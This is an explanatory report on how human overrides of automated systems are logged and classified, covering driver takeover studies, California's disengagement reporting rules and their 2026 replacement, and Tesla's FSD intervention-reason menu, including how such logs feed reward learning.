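# Separating safety, preference and convenience in human override logs

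## What an override log records and why people override

An override is a human action that stops, replaces or refuses what an automated system was doing or proposing. Examples include a driver braking while the car steers itself, a programmer rejecting a suggested line of code, and a doctor dismissing a drug alert. Software often records these events, along with any context or reason given, in an override log. Engineers read these logs to find faults and use them to train later versions of the system. Training on them is difficult because people override for very different reasons, and many logs contain the action without the reason.

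For example, a car is on a main road with its driver-assistance system on. The system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. At 08:14:07 the car is approaching a junction at 45 mph, 25 metres behind another vehicle. The driver presses the brake and the system switches off. Engineers would call this a takeover (the human assumes control) and a disengagement (the automation switches off, whether the human or the vehicle caused it). The log records the time, the speed, the gap, the brake press and the automation's change from on to off in one line.

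Any of four drivers could have produced that line. The first saw that a cyclist the car's sensors had missed was about to swerve out. The second noticed that the car was about to drive past the turning. The third found 25 metres too close, although the car would have held that gap safely. The fourth was late for work and wanted to drive faster than the automation would, so they touched the brake as a quick way to switch it off.

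All four motives appear in the interviews with 103 Tesla users reported in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023). One driver took over when the car followed another vehicle towards a red light without slowing. Others said they took over because of wrong map data, because they felt the car came too close to the traffic ahead, or because they were "in a little bit of a hurry" and the system drove more cautiously than they did.

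A longer recording separates some of these cases. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 real takeovers with 20 seconds of video and signals around each. They attributed about 60% of the takeovers to a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign. Most of the rest happened while the car was keeping its lane or following traffic, where a hazard, a disliked gap and impatience are hardest to tell apart. The labels covered only the driving situation, not the motive. Even so, team members who relabelled 325 clips blind agreed with the first label 79.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

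### Four reasons and a test for them

A reviewer can't see a person's motive in a log line, but can try to work out what would probably have happened if the person had done nothing.

| Likely outcome without the override | Class | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm or a serious hazard | Safety correction | The car hits or nearly hits the cyclist |
| Wrong but not dangerous | Error correction | The car misses the turning |
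| Acceptable, but the person liked another outcome better | Preference override | The car holds a 25-metre gap |
| Acceptable, but it costs more time, effort or attention | Convenience override | The driver arrives later |

The reviewer goes down the rows in order and stops at the first that fits. One of Nordhoff and De Winter's drivers took over to avoid a head-on collision at 40 mph, but thought the car would probably have corrected itself. This is still a safety correction under the top row, because a car pointed at oncoming traffic is a "serious hazard" even if it usually recovers. Another driver brakes for slowing traffic 80% of the time despite being "pretty sure it would stop". If that driver is right about the car, these are preference overrides, however unsafe the moment felt. A reviewer using this test may therefore contradict the person who was there, which is a real drawback.

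Override logs need a category for error corrections as well as safety, preference and convenience, because an override to correct a missed turning fits none of those three. Filing it under safety would fill that category with harmless events, and filing it under preference would record a fault as a matter of taste. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) covers 17 drivers who commuted in Porsches with a speed-control assistant and spoke the reason for each intervention into a phone. With every driver weighted equally, 53.7% of interventions expressed personal preference and 12.3% corrected wrong input, such as a misread speed sign or a parked car that the system took for traffic. Fixing the misread sign helps every driver, but six of the 17 accounted for over 80% of the interventions to slow down later for a lower speed limit,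 and retuning the car to suit those six would probably annoy most of the others.

Another 27.7% of the interventions dealt with traffic situations that the assistant was not designed to handle. Schwager and colleagues class these as system limitations. That is sensible for an engineer deciding what to build next, but the category mixes overrides that the test above would separate. In most, the driver braked to give way or to stop at a red light when the car would otherwise have driven on, so these look like safety corrections. In some, the driver only restarted the system after a long standstill. A further 2.3% of the interventions were accidental.

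People who supervise robots also override for convenience, as drivers do. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) used a robot arm whose movements included deliberate failures and inefficiencies, on the view that both prompt people to step in, and collected 3,585 corrections from 120 participants. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one supervisor gave an exploring robot time to work alone, then intervened because it was navigating inefficiently.

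An override can also have more than one motive. One Tesla driver explained switching the system off by saying "at some point it becomes dangerous, and it's easier for me". Another speeds up when the car drives too slowly, both out of courtesy to the drivers behind and because they might get annoyed and do something unsafe. A workable rule is to classify each override by the worst likely outcome and record the other motives as secondary labels, which requires a log that allows more than one reason.

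The test's weak point is that the outcome without the override never happened. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that they cannot tell from their recordings how a conflict would have developed had the assistance stayed on. Nobody knows this about a car on a public road, but experimenters can know it about a robot whose movements they script. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed shapes into matching holes. The experimenters had fixed every path in advance, so they knew which placements would have failed if nobody had touched the arm.

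### What a log holds and what it lacks

A complete log entry would record seven things: the situation just before the override, what the system did or proposed, what the person did, the time, who the person was, the reason they gave, and the outcome. Wang and Zhou's dataset comes close to recording most of them. Each takeover has a front-view video and 13 files of signals, with up to 100 readings a second, covering the pedals, the steering, the planned speed, the lane lines and the vehicle ahead. The dataset also identifies the driver and the drive, but it has no field for why the driver acted.

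Even signals this dense can omit the reason for a takeover. In 97 of the 323 takeovers that reviewers labelled as rapid closing on a vehicle ahead, a vehicle plainly visible in the video was absent, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. Anyone classifying those takeovers from the signals alone could conclude that the driver had braked for no reason.

The time of an override is also harder to record than it sounds. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system registered as off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. A driver can also cancel with a button, which doesn't show up in the pedal data, and the system can switch itself off. A log that records only the switch from on to off therefore mixes overrides with events that no human started.

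New international rules require automated vehicles to carry a data storage system for safety-relevant data, UN News (2026) reported in June. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary of recommendations for these recorders, they must store time-stamped activations and deactivations, plus vehicle and sensor data around events such as collisions. TRL's *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, a guide from a British transport research company, adds the operator's status and control inputs, the surroundings and any system faults. These items would help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but they don't include the operator's reason for an override.

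An override log can contain stated or inferred reasons. The person who overrides the system states a reason by menu, code, text or voice, as with Tesla's four-option menu. A reviewer or a model infers a reason later from the record. Schwager and colleagues asked for spoken reasons because earlier attempts to deduce people's reasons from vehicle data had proved difficult and ambiguous.

The other large gap is the non-override, when a person could have stepped in but did not. Event logs usually begin when somebody acts, so they miss the uneventful hours around the event. To find out what made a takeover more likely, Wang and Zhou had to go back to the full drives and sample over 1,200 stretches in which the car was closing on another vehicle and the driver left the system on. They caution that estimating the actual probability of a takeover requires continuous driving data, which a collection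 of clips does not provide.

### How a log becomes training data

Learning from overrides rests on the idea that what people do is evidence of what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turned this into a general formula. It uses the notion of reward, the number that training pushes a learning system to increase. A person chooses among some options, each option leads to a course of events, and each course of events has a reward r. For a driver who can either brake or do nothing:

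P(brake) = exp(β · r(brake)) / [exp(β · r(brake)) + exp(β · r(do nothing))]

The number β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option. At β = 1, with braking worth 2 more than doing nothing, the driver brakes 88% of the time. A learner is not given the reward function r, so it uses the formula to infer r from the driver's choices. When the driver brakes, the learner assigns more probability to reward functions under which braking is better than doing nothing. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it counts as evidence against those reward functions.

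What the learner infers then depends on the list of options, which the designer usually has to guess. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. For example, the late driver from 08:14:07 could either stay with a cautious system or switch it off and go faster. If the designer guesses that she was choosing between slowing down and keeping her speed, the learner will infer that she wanted to go slower.

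Developers can turn a log into training data in four main ways. The most direct is to train the system to copy what the person did in each situation after the takeover, treating the correction as a demonstration. This method ignores why the person acted, so the system learns to copy the late driver's speeding as well as the swerve around the cyclist. It also requires the human's actions to be close to optimal. *Q-OIL* (2026), a robot-learning paper, examined this on about 40,000 steps of human intervention and found that the interventions did not consistently improve the robot's prospects and were worse than deliberate demonstrations. Copying also leaves out non-overrides, unless the trainer includes the stretches that nobody corrected and so counts them as endorsed.

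A more modest claim is that the human's action was better than the machine's, without being ideal. That gives a preference pair: two outputs, one marked as better. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the robot keeps displaying the next few steps it plans. When a person takes over, each rejected plan goes into a pair with the steps the person then carried out. The plan on display when the person lets go counts as accepted, so it never appears as the worse half. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) trains a scoring model F on pairs of this kind, using

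P(human's action is better) = σ((F(human) − F(robot)) / τ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and τ sets how much a difference in score counts. This is the two-option formula again, with 1/τ in place of β.

Chatbot developers use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to one prompt and pick the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, on those picks until it can score answers that no human has rated. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. When a user rejects a draft and rewrites it, the two versions can serve as such a pair, so nobody has to run a separate comparison.

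A pair doesn't record how much better the preferred output was, or in what respect. Braking for the cyclist and braking for a wider gap each produce one pair, and the two pairs count equally. A moment without an override normally produces no pair, so it has no direct effect. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) gets extra pairs from the run-up to a correction, on the hypothesis that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until they stepped in. That is plausible for a robot heading for the wrong hole, but less so for an impatient driver, whose mood may have changed while the car drove exactly as before.

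The crudest way to learn from overrides is to score each one as minus 1 and the rest of the time as 0. This treats every override as equally bad and every stretch without one as equally fine, and neither assumption holds for real supervisors. Jeon and colleagues point to evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, and the shape-sorting experiment is consistent with this. Participants needlessly corrected 9.8% of the placements that would have succeeded when the robot was mostly competent, against 2.0% when it was mostly incompetent, so a robot can be penalized for having raised expectations. They also failed to correct 11.3% of the coming failures with the incompetent robot, against 2.8% with the competent one, and each of those failures would be scored 0. Wang and colleagues consider missed corrections more damaging than needless ones, since a needless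 correction still guides the robot to the right hole. However, that guidance only helps a learner that uses the corrected path. If the learner receives only the minus 1, a needless correction punishes a good movement.

Finally, a developer can leave the system as it is and put a filter in front of it. The filter is a model that estimates, from the situation and the proposed action, how likely a person is to override. Above some threshold, it blocks the action or asks first. Wang's work includes a similar model, trained to forecast how many seconds remain before a person corrects a robot arm, with an average error of about one second in its better versions. A filter treats likely overrides the same way whatever the motive behind them. If it were trained on a log like the Porsche drivers', more than half of the overrides it learned to predict would be matters of taste. It also depends more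 heavily on non-overrides than the other routes do, because it uses them as examples of acceptable behaviour, including those recorded while the supervisor was looking elsewhere.

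## California's disengagement reports

Companies usually keep their override logs private, but California made part of them public. From 2014 until 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing self-driving vehicles on the state's roads, required permit holders to report certain disengagements and published the reports every year. The DMV ended the reports largely because companies argued that most disengagements have little to do with safety.

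### What companies had to report

The rule was section 227.50 of the state's motor vehicle regulations. The 2024 text, as reproduced on the legal website Justia (*Section 227.50*), defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when "a failure of the autonomous technology is ..." or when safe operation "requires" the test driver to switch the automation off and take control immediately. If nobody is in the driver's seat, a switch-off counts when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires it.

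Companies filed their reports by 1 January, covering the twelve months to the end of November. Each disengagement had its own row, which gave the company, permit, date, vehicle and type of road, as well as whether the car could operate without a driver and whether one was present. The row also recorded who or what started the disengagement (the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and the facts that caused it, in language a non-technical person could understand. Companies also reported how many miles each car drove itself each month. The form had no field for the car's speed, the driver's own reason or what happened next.

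The word "requires" in Section 227.50 left each company to judge whether the car would have stayed safe without the takeover. The section set no minimum distance or time to collision, and companies didn't have to count the takeovers they left out. A company could replay a takeover in simulation and then decide that it had been unnecessary.

The rule required companies to report safety corrections and technology failures of any severity, but not preference or convenience overrides. However, each company used its own criteria to decide which overrides to report before anyone else saw the data.

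### What the written causes reveal

Companies also described causes in very different ways. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, listed "perception discrepancies" among its most frequent reasons in its 2017 filing, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. When the DMV made Waymo explain the term, the company said it meant that a camera, radar or lidar (a laser sensor) "fails to detect an object correctly". Consumer Watchdog still wanted to know how many of these failures came from cameras and how many from lidars.

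*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) quotes two descriptions from the 2023 reports. In one, the driver disengaged "upon judging that vehicle was too close to road/lane boundary". The company gave the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue", which is so broad that it rules out very little. In the other, the driver took over because the test car "went into a fallback trajectory state immediately after engaging". This describes what the software was doing, but not whether anything was in the car's way.

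Ward tried to sort all 6,584 entries that 21 companies filed for 2023. Removing duplicates left 312 distinct descriptions, each used about 21 times on average. Ward then used topic modelling, which finds words that tend to occur together, to describe each text as a mixture of ten topics. A clustering algorithm grouped texts with similar mixtures. Ward tested between two and ten clusters, kept eight because those groups were the most distinct, and named each cluster by hand from its most common words.

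One cluster, "safety protocol deviations", held 3,566 entries, or about 54% of the total. Ward describes these as cases where the car's decisions differed from the safe behaviour people expected. In 1,926 of them, an incorrect prediction led the car to produce an unsatisfactory motion plan.

The method can't establish that more than half of the disengagements prevented something dangerous. The cluster behind that figure also includes faults in the module that records data. Each company also tended to reuse its own templates, so grouping reports by wording may separate them by company style as much as by cause. One stock sentence filed hundreds of times can dominate the results.

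The text cleaning may also have made notes about good weather look like notes about weather trouble. In Ward's worked example, it removes "non-inclement" from "non-inclement weather" and keeps "weather". "Weather" is one of the most common words in the cluster that Ward named "adverse condition system failures", so some of those failures may have happened in good weather.

In the 312 distinct descriptions, "accelerator" appears 65 times and "brake" 36 times. A driver who presses the accelerator may be rescuing a car that has stopped in fast traffic, but many were probably just speeding up a slow one. These counts include each description only once, although some were filed far more often than others. Still, they suggest that some companies reported takeovers that were hardly necessary for safe operation.

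Earlier research supports this. Ward reports that Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2022) found that test drivers started 80% of the disengagements in the reports up to 2020, either as a precaution or because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable. Sinha and colleagues (2021) found that disengagements started by the system became rarer as companies gained experience, while those started by drivers stayed common. Ward attributes this to a lack of trust in the technology, which is plausible, but companies may also have moved their cars to harder roads or told drivers to step in early. The form recorded who acted but had no field that would show which explanation is right.

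Anderberg and Olsson tried to turn reports up to 2022 into virtual driving tests, but found the entries repetitive and often too short on detail to reconstruct what had happened. Without a reconstruction, an outsider can't tell a safety correction from a preference override. The free text can show which parts of its system a company blames and whether its explanations change from year to year. But the company writes it for a regulator, and it may not match what the driver was thinking.

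### Why miles per disengagement doesn't rank companies

Dividing each company's autonomous miles by its disengagements doesn't reliably show which company is safest, because companies can differ in which takeovers they report. Suppose two companies drive identical cars for 100,000 miles each, and each company's drivers take over 100 times. Company A reports every takeover, which gives 1,000 miles per disengagement. Company B reports only the 10 takeovers it decides were required for safe operation, which gives 10,000 and makes its identical cars look ten times safer.

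The figure also depends on where the cars drive. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), again in Ward's summary, found that cars were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways and interstates. A company could therefore change its figure by changing its routes. It could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would improve the figure but make testing more dangerous.

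The figure also does not reflect how serious each event was, because a near miss and a harmless sensor fault each count as one disengagement. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) counted about one accident for every 178 disengagements in the reports up to January 2017.

In its February 2026 announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, the DMV said that disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". It also said that companies with testing permits had driven more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between 1 December 2024 and 30 November 2025.

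That mileage excludes private roads, other states and simulation. It also excludes systems that need constant supervision (those below Level 3 on the industry's automation scale), such as the ones the Tesla and Porsche drivers used. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements under deployment permits, which cover service to the public after testing. This last exemption probably distorts comparisons most, because a company's most mature operations may no longer appear in the reports while its experimental ones still do.

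Comparing a single company's figures over time can still be useful if its roads, drivers and reporting policy stay much the same. The DMV could ask a company about these conditions, while the public had only the form. The DMV also used the reports as a starting point for conversations about faults and fixes.

### How the rule changed

In April 2025 the DMV proposed almost the opposite of what it eventually adopted. The draft text (California DMV, 2025) would have required companies to report all disengagements every month, except those for planned tests or because the car had reached the edge of its operating area. It covered any deactivation the test driver judged "appropriate", regardless of what a simulation later predicted. The *Initial Statement of Reasons* (California DMV, 2025) says the department wanted consistent categories, more timely information, and data even on takeovers that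 a company later found unnecessary.

Companies would also have picked a primary cause from a fixed list, and a secondary cause if there was one. The list covered software problems (such as mapping, perception, prediction and motion planning), technical faults, conditions outside the car's design limits, and the actions of other road users, including animals. It had no entry for caution, discomfort or preference. If a driver took over because they disliked a safe gap, the company would have had to file the takeover under something like "motion planning discrepancy". The proposal would have made the count much more complete, but it would still have recorded many matters of taste as faults.

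Companies objected to the wider count. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' group, had already questioned whether disengagements were a valid measure of safety in comments on an earlier draft. The DMV received 80 written comments on the April proposal and heard 30 speakers. Industry commenters argued that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons, especially during testing, so reporting everything would obscure the events that mattered. They preferred to report system failures and stuck vehicles.

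Two public commenters suggested a "strike system" that would record near misses when the automated car was shown to be at fault. The DMV rejected this as too rigid. It pointed instead to its powers to restrict or suspend permits, its wider data reporting, and the safety case that each company must now submit, a structured argument supported by evidence.

The DMV sided with the companies on disengagements. Its December 2025 revision replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures, to avoid what its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* calls "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group objected that the safety benefit of the new reporting was hard to assess and that the timetable was too short. It asked for reports to be due no earlier than the end of the following month. The DMV gave companies 120 days to prepare,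 but kept the monthly deadline for test reports at around the fifteenth.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* justifies the change partly by misdescribing the old rule. It says companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones, but section 227.50 didn't require that. The description fits the department's April 2025 proposal much better. The companies' complaint had some basis, since their reports evidently contained many cautious takeovers. But the DMV could have kept those takeovers in the reports and asked companies to label them separately, which would have made the safety events easier to find.

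The DMV finalized the rules on 28 April 2026, according to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, and they took effect the same day, according to TÜV Rheinland's regulatory notice *USA*. Disengagement reporting therefore ended that day, and section 227.50 now covers permit hearings. The duty to report system failures began 120 days later, on 26 August. In between, companies had to report collisions but neither disengagements nor system failures.

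The last annual reports cover the period to 30 November 2025. The next set would have been due on 1 January 2027, after the repeal, so the disengagements from December 2025 to late April 2026 may never become public. The rules could still change because the California Teamsters union has promised a legal challenge.

### What counts now

The new reports cover a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. It does not include choosing the destination. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines the failure as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the automation from "reliably performing its portion" of that task on a sustained basis. Degraded performance can also qualify.

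When a company tests with a driver, it must report each time the driver takes over in response to such a failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. The report gives the date, time and coordinates, and describes the cause using set categories such as software, hardware, weather and other road users. If the four drivers who braked at 08:14:07 had been testing a self-driving car in California, the three versions of the rule would have applied to them as follows.

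| Why the driver took over | Section 227.50 | April 2025 proposal | Rule adopted in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car missed a cyclist about to swerve out | Report | Report | Report if the company considers this a malfunction |
| The car was about to pass the turning | Report if the company considers this a technology failure | Report | Report if the company considers this a malfunction |
| The driver disliked a safe gap | Don't report | Report | Don't report |
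| The driver was late for work | Don't report | Report | Don't report |

The cyclist is the most worrying case. Under the old rule, the company had to decide whether safety required the takeover. Now it has to decide whether something malfunctioned. The answers differ when every component works as designed and the car still makes a dangerous decision. This matters for entries like the 1,926 about wrong predictions in 2023, because the definition doesn't clearly settle whether a wrong prediction is a malfunction. It includes software among the causes, which supports counting a wrong prediction as one, but a company could argue that nothing had broken and the software wasn't good enough yet.

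The California DMV presents the narrower duty as a way to avoid reports of "non-safety-relevant events". This treats every takeover without a system failure as irrelevant to safety, but a test driver may take over to prevent a crash that a fully functioning car was about to cause.

Other new reports will cover some of these events. Companies must report hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, when a car in autonomous mode slows by at least 3 metres per second and brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. But a test driver who brakes for a cyclist normally switches the autonomous mode off, so if the driver prevents a collision, the event may appear in neither a braking report nor a collision report. The DMV also dropped its plan to make companies explain the causes of each braking event when they apply for certain permits, because written accounts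 take so much labour to collect and review.

Dropping the discretionary takeovers also loses useful information, even if none of them prevented harm. They show where trained drivers are uneasy with the car, and a full count would help outsiders judge how strictly a company filters its reports. A company with ten failures among 20 takeovers probably has a very different car, or a very different reading of "malfunction", from one with ten among 5,000. The old reports never gave a full count, but the April 2025 proposal would have come close to providing one.

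The company still decides which takeovers to report. Its application for a permit to deploy its cars must include the system failures from the previous year, so it can make the application look better by reading "malfunction" narrowly. The DMV can demand up to 30 seconds of sensor data about a failure that the company has reported, but it can't question an unreported takeover unless it learns about it some other way.

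## Tesla's menu asking drivers why they took over

Tesla asks drivers why they took over, whereas the California reports gave the company's account. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route under the driver's supervision. Since late April 2026, drivers who take over have had to pick a reason from a menu on the car's main screen or record a voice note. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, FSD had nearly half a million active subscribers that spring, and drivers had covered 10 billion miles with it. Even a small share of false answers would therefore produce many bad records.

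### How the menu changed

Tesla first collected drivers' comments on disengagements by voice. In 2023 it added "Voice Drive Notes", which let drivers record these comments hands-free, as Not Tesla App's *Tesla Releases FSD Beta 11.3.3* reported. The notes were optional, and the on-screen prompt disappeared after a few seconds if the driver ignored it.

Tesla added the menu in FSD v14.3.2, released on 23 April 2026, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.8* (2026), a copy of the release notes. Drivers could choose Preference, Comfort, Critical or Other. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Tesla had replaced Other with Navigation by 29 April. Teslarati's *Tesla begins probing owners on FSD’s navigation errors* attributes the change to complaints from owners, who often took over because of wrong speed limits, poor routes or directions to the back of a building, and had to file these under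 Other.

Electrek reports that the same update made answering compulsory. The prompt stayed on the screen until the driver chose an option or recorded a note, and at first it blocked the navigation and climate controls. By 1 May, Tesla had introduced the menu's third version in just over a week. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) describes how this version moved the menu into a smaller panel and renamed "Comfort" to "Discomfort".

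Drivers could still avoid answering by double-tapping the microphone button on the steering wheel, which sent Tesla an empty voice note and cleared the panel, until Tesla removed this shortcut. Malik, in *Tesla Closes Loophole That Let Drivers Skip FSD Disengagement Feedback*, noticed the removal while testing FSD, though he describes the shortcut as a double tap on the scroll wheel. Michell (2026), in *Tesla cambia su sistema FSD*, reported on 20 June that Tesla was removing shortcuts and requiring drivers to justify every intervention.

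The menu may have gained a fifth option in v14.3.3, which Tesla released on 17 May. One owner wrote on a forum that this version has an option for parking, but the release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026), don't mention it. They do list a counter showing how far the car has driven without an intervention, along with the driver's longest streak. A driver with a long streak might put off a takeover to protect it. That would do little harm if the car was only driving too slowly, but it could be dangerous if the driver was unsure whether the car had detected a pedestrian.

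Tesla was probably still asking drivers for their reasons in the autumn. Version 14.3.13 came out in October with the same release notes as the previous version, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026).

### What Tesla has said about the answers

Tesla explains the menu in a single line of its release notes, inviting drivers to help improve the system by "selecting an intervention reason on the main screen after taking over". It doesn't define the options, mention that an answer is compulsory or explain how it uses the answers.

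In the v14.3.2 notes, Tesla also describes how it trains FSD by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns to earn a higher reward. Tesla credits better handling of complicated traffic lights to training on hard examples from customers' cars. It also added rewards for "better proactive safety" around small animals. Critical tags would be an obvious way to find useful training examples, but Tesla doesn't say in the notes that it uses them this way.

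Electrek argues that compulsory answers give Tesla a cleaner training signal, and Teslarati expects the Navigation option to feed cleaner data into the company's neural networks. Both ideas are plausible, but neither outlet quotes Tesla confirming them.

Drivers' experience doesn't settle the matter either. Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, has sent feedback from his car for years and has seen some of the problems he reported improve in later updates, but Teslarati describes long-term owners who see the same map errors year after year. Tesla may have fixed Lambert's problems using other data, and it may have read the map complaints without managing to act on them.

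How much a false answer matters depends on what Tesla does with it. If engineers use Critical tags to choose which recordings to watch, a false one wastes a few minutes. If Tesla trains on the tags without anyone checking the recordings, the system could learn to avoid a good manoeuvre. And if Tesla counts the tags to judge whether a new version is safer, false ones could mislead Tesla about the whole fleet.

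### How the options fit the four reasons

Each option corresponds roughly to one class of override, but takeovers from other classes can easily end up in it.

| Option | Main class | What else drivers may file there |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Safety correction | Moments that felt dangerous but that the car would have handled |
| Navigation | Error correction | Acceptable routes the driver disliked, or a wrong speed limit that created a hazard |
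| Discomfort | Preference override | Real hazards that the driver thought too minor for Critical |
| Preference | Preference override | Convenience overrides, and takeovers that fit no option |

Of the four drivers who braked at 08:14:07, the one who saw the cyclist would presumably choose Critical, and the one about to miss the turning would choose Navigation. The driver who disliked the 25-metre gap could reasonably choose either Discomfort or Preference. No option fits the late driver well. Preference is the closest, but choosing it would suggest that she wants the car to drive faster in general, though she may be happy with its speed on other mornings.

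Renaming the menu options may also have changed which ones drivers chose. Internet Info Agency rendered the original Comfort option as "Ride Comfort", which suggests jerky braking or rough steering. The new label, "Discomfort", could also cover a driver's unease about a lorry in the next lane. An apparent trend in answers from before to after the change might therefore come only from the new wording.

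When Tesla removed "Other" from the menu, some ordinary faults no longer fit any option. Suppose the car stays stopped at a green light on an empty road, and the driver presses the accelerator and then takes over. Nothing dangerous happened and the route was right, but the car still made a mistake. Without "Other", the driver has to report that mistake as a matter of taste or comfort, or as an emergency. However, people can overuse an "other" option, as some doctors do when giving a reason for dismissing drug alerts.

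The missing option that owners mention most is parking by hand. TeslaMagz gives the example of a driver who takes over to back into a charging space, and reports that many owners choose Preference in such cases even when they have no complaint about the car. Their answers may look to Tesla like criticism of a drive that went well. One Cybertruck owner always parks by hand, including at home, so he or she has to answer the question twice on every outing.

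Drivers also change their minds about where they are going, and sometimes they switch FSD off by accident. Steering, pressing the brake or pressing the right scroll wheel disengages it, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. Tesla's September 2026 release notes, reposted by eastexsteve (2026) in *Tesla's latest software update is a biggie*, describe a feature that can turn FSD on when it "may have been unintentionally disengaged". The menu options that reporters describe don't include one for accidental disengagement.

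Tesla could avoid some of these ambiguous takeovers by asking drivers in advance what they want, since a setting records a preference far more clearly than a takeover does. It already does this to some extent, including in FSD v14.3 Lite, released on 20 October for older cars. According to Tessie's *2026.38.5.10 release notes & statistics*, drivers can choose whether the car should finish in a parking lot, on the street or in a driveway, and the car remembers their preferred parking position for each destination. They can also choose between more cautious and more assertive driving.

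### Whether to require an answer

The best argument for requiring an answer is that voluntary feedback probably misses some of the most important takeovers. A driver who has just avoided a crash is unlikely to answer a prompt that disappears within seconds, while one annoyed by the same bad turn every morning may report it every time. Voluntary reports could therefore include many complaints about routes and few accounts of near misses.

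A prompt that stays on the screen gives drivers time to recover before they answer. Tesla North reports that one FSD tester, who posts as Dirty Tesla, liked being able to answer "later when I'm ready". But drivers who answer later can forget why they took over. In *Massive UI bug and workaround*, a thread on a Cybertruck owners' forum, cybergriz wrote that he often doesn't remember the panel until it gets in his way, and that "by then I forget why I disengaged".

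Answering straight away is a more serious problem, because the panel appears just when the driver has taken control and needs to look at the road. Electrek reports that several owners have raised this concern. Tesla could remove the distraction by waiting until the car is parked to ask, but drivers would then have even longer to forget why they took over.

Compulsory answers can also be false. Several drivers told Electrek that they tap any option to clear the screen. In the forum thread, one owner wrote that he usually hits Critical or double-taps the microphone, and hoped that Tesla would notice the bad data. Another chooses Critical partly in protest, because he is "critical of this method". These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to complain in public, so they don't establish how common the habit is, but they show that at least some drivers falsely choose Critical, the category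 where accuracy matters most.

Tesla might find these drivers by looking for people who choose Critical after almost every trip. But Tesla North describes the voice messages as anonymous, and if the menu answers are anonymous too, Tesla may not be able to link one driver's answers.

Voice notes let a driver give more than one reason, such as that the gap felt too small and that they were in a hurry, whereas the menu takes only one answer. In the same thread, an owner who had used the microphone for years argued that it gives Tesla precise information and that the menu forces answers into fixed categories. However, a person or a model has to interpret each recording, which takes more work than counting taps.

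### Why random answers hurt the Critical category most

To see how much random taps can distort the data, suppose Tesla collects 1,000 takeovers, of which 50 (5%) are truly critical. Drivers answer truthfully 80% of the time. The other 20% of answers are random taps, spread evenly over the four options regardless of what happened.

| | Tagged Critical | Truly critical among those |
|---|---|---|
| 800 truthful answers | 40 | 40 |
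| 200 random taps | 50 | 2.5 |
| Total | 90 | 42.5 |

Tesla would see 9% of takeovers tagged Critical, although the true figure is 5%. Only about 47% of those tagged Critical would be critical (0.0425/0.09). For every 1,000 takeovers, an average of 7.5 critical ones would be tagged with one of the other three options.

If p is the true share of a category and r is the share of random answers, then

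share tagged = (1 − r) · p + r/4

The first term shrinks as the category gets rarer, but r/4 stays the same. In this example, each option receives 50 random taps regardless of how many takeovers belong in it, while Critical receives only 40 truthful answers. If 60% of the takeovers were matters of preference, the Preference option would receive 480 truthful answers and 50 random ones, and about 96% of its tags would be right.

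The random taps would also hide progress. Suppose a new version of FSD halves the number of critical takeovers to 25 in every 1,000, and drivers' habits stay the same. Critical tags would fall by only 22%, from 90 to 70. Only about 30% of those tags would now be right, so Tesla could trust a Critical tag less as the car became safer.

This would distort miles per critical intervention, a figure that matters to Tesla. In January 2025, more than a year before the menu appeared, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, praised data collected by volunteer drivers that showed 724 highway miles per critical intervention with a new version of FSD, up from 85 with earlier ones (Fortune, 2025). Suppose Tesla calculated the same figure from its menu, and the 1,000 takeovers in the example came from 10,000 miles of driving. The true figure would be 200 miles per critical takeover, but the figure calculated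 from the tags would be 111.

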